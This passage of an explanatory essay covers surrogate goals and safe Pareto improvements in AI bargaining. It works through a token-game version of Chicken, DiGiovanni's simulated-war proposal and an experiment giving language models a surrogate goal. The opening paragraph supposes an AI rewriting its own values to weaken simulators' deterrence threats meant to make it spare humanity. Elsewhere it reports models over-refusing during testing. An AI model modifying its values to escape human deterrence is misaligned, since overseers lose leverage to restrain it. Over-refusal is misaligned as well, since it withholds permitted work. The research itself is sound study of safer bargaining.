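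An AI could respond to a deterrence simulation in a similar way. Suppose simulators say that they will torture defiant copies, which would use some computing power. The AI could modify itself to care as much about the simulators wasting that much computing power as it does about the torture. If the simulators could verify this change, they could threaten to waste the computing power instead of threatening torture, and the AI would be just as likely to spare humanity. This self-modification would be harder to use against Nelson's threat of shutdown, because shutting down a copy saves computing power, and the simulators would want a substitute that used no more.

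### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed surrogate goals into a more general theory. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* does this however the players would have played the original game, so they don't have to agree about who would have won.

In their original version, players hand the game over to representatives and give them altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that this requires a lot of insight into how the representatives make decisions, and seems unattainable when people decide for themselves. They propose commitments that anyone can check by watching what the players do. In one type, the players first play a *token game* by writing their moves on paper and revealing them together. The players have agreed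 in advance what to do in the real game after each combination of these moves, which otherwise have no effect.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. Each driver can dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0. The second driver would never concede, because swerving is always better for them. The drivers agree to play a token game and to pay each other afterwards. The table lists the first driver's payoff first.

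| What the drivers choose | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The drivers therefore have the same incentives and should make the same choices, but no result is worse for either of them and most are better. To produce the second row, the second driver concedes in the real game and the first pays them 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", a random draw sends them into a real crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so the threat of a crash is still real but they crash less often.

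Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially larger and more common than under earlier methods.

DiGiovanni describes another method, in which two sides simulate a war instead of fighting one. They bargain as they otherwise would, and if they can't agree, they accept the result of the simulated war. This reduces the damage from incompatible commitments, but it can also encourage such commitments. Suppose that, whenever the supplier has signed and the customer has committed to refusing, they replace the lawsuit with an arrangement that gives each side what it would have got by giving in. The customer then gets 2 and the supplier 1, instead of 0 each. But the customer then loses nothing by refusing and the supplier loses nothing by signing, so both may take a harder line.

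DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He expects agents to join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more, and he proposes two ways to make this condition precise.

- *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins.
- *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join.

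Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side wouldn't join. This agent meets the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni regards it as an open question whether the second is necessary.

A commenter on the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but that early AIs or their developers might accidentally rule it out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the organisation has begun to evaluate models for commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but that very limited capacity is holding back the work.

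### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its business directory. Each scenario has three versions:

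- an ordinary threat, such as spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant at a stated cost to the company
- a surrogate threat, in which the company will burn the same amount of its own money
- a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers compared four methods meant to make the model give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. The modified model also had to keep ignoring pointless threats and behave as before in other situations.

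1. **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and include examples of different kinds of threats.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train GPT-3.5 further, on surrogate threats paired with suitable responses, so that it responds to them as it would to ordinary threats.
3. **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat. It then responds to the new version in a separate context, without seeing the original threat or any mention of surrogate goals.
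4. **Three steps with fine-tuning.** This is the same, except that the researchers train the model to do the rewriting.

They sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often the model gave in. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was nearly as good, and prompting did much worse. For GPT-3.5, though, the three-step method produced results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

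The three-step method had the fewest side effects. A model with this surrogate goal shouldn't start protecting money from fire when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues checked this in 1,216 other situations where a model could prevent money from burning, and roughly estimated how much its probability of doing so changed.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
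| Prompting, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some standard ability tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores didn't drop. The models are old, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, so the figures may not apply to current models.

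In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that models have seen few pointless threats in training. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves of bread, they probably have some reason to think the other person would mind. Some models also took "burning money" to mean wasting it. The researchers had to add instructions about pointless threats and literal burning before they could test surrogate goals.

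The main results show that a model can apply a definition of a surrogate threat when it is given one and the text states both the demand and the penalty. They don't show that real threateners would switch to burning money, because the models only read about threats and had no opponent to bargain with. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing. A restaurant owner could answer damaging rumours with an advertising campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

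The three versions of each scenario also differ only in what the company says it will do. A model can tell them apart without determining whether the company would do it anyway, but that is the difference between the base game and the variant. To apply the refusal test to Nelson's promise, an AI would have to work out how the simulators treat AIs they know will refuse, which it couldn't learn from the promise's wording alone.
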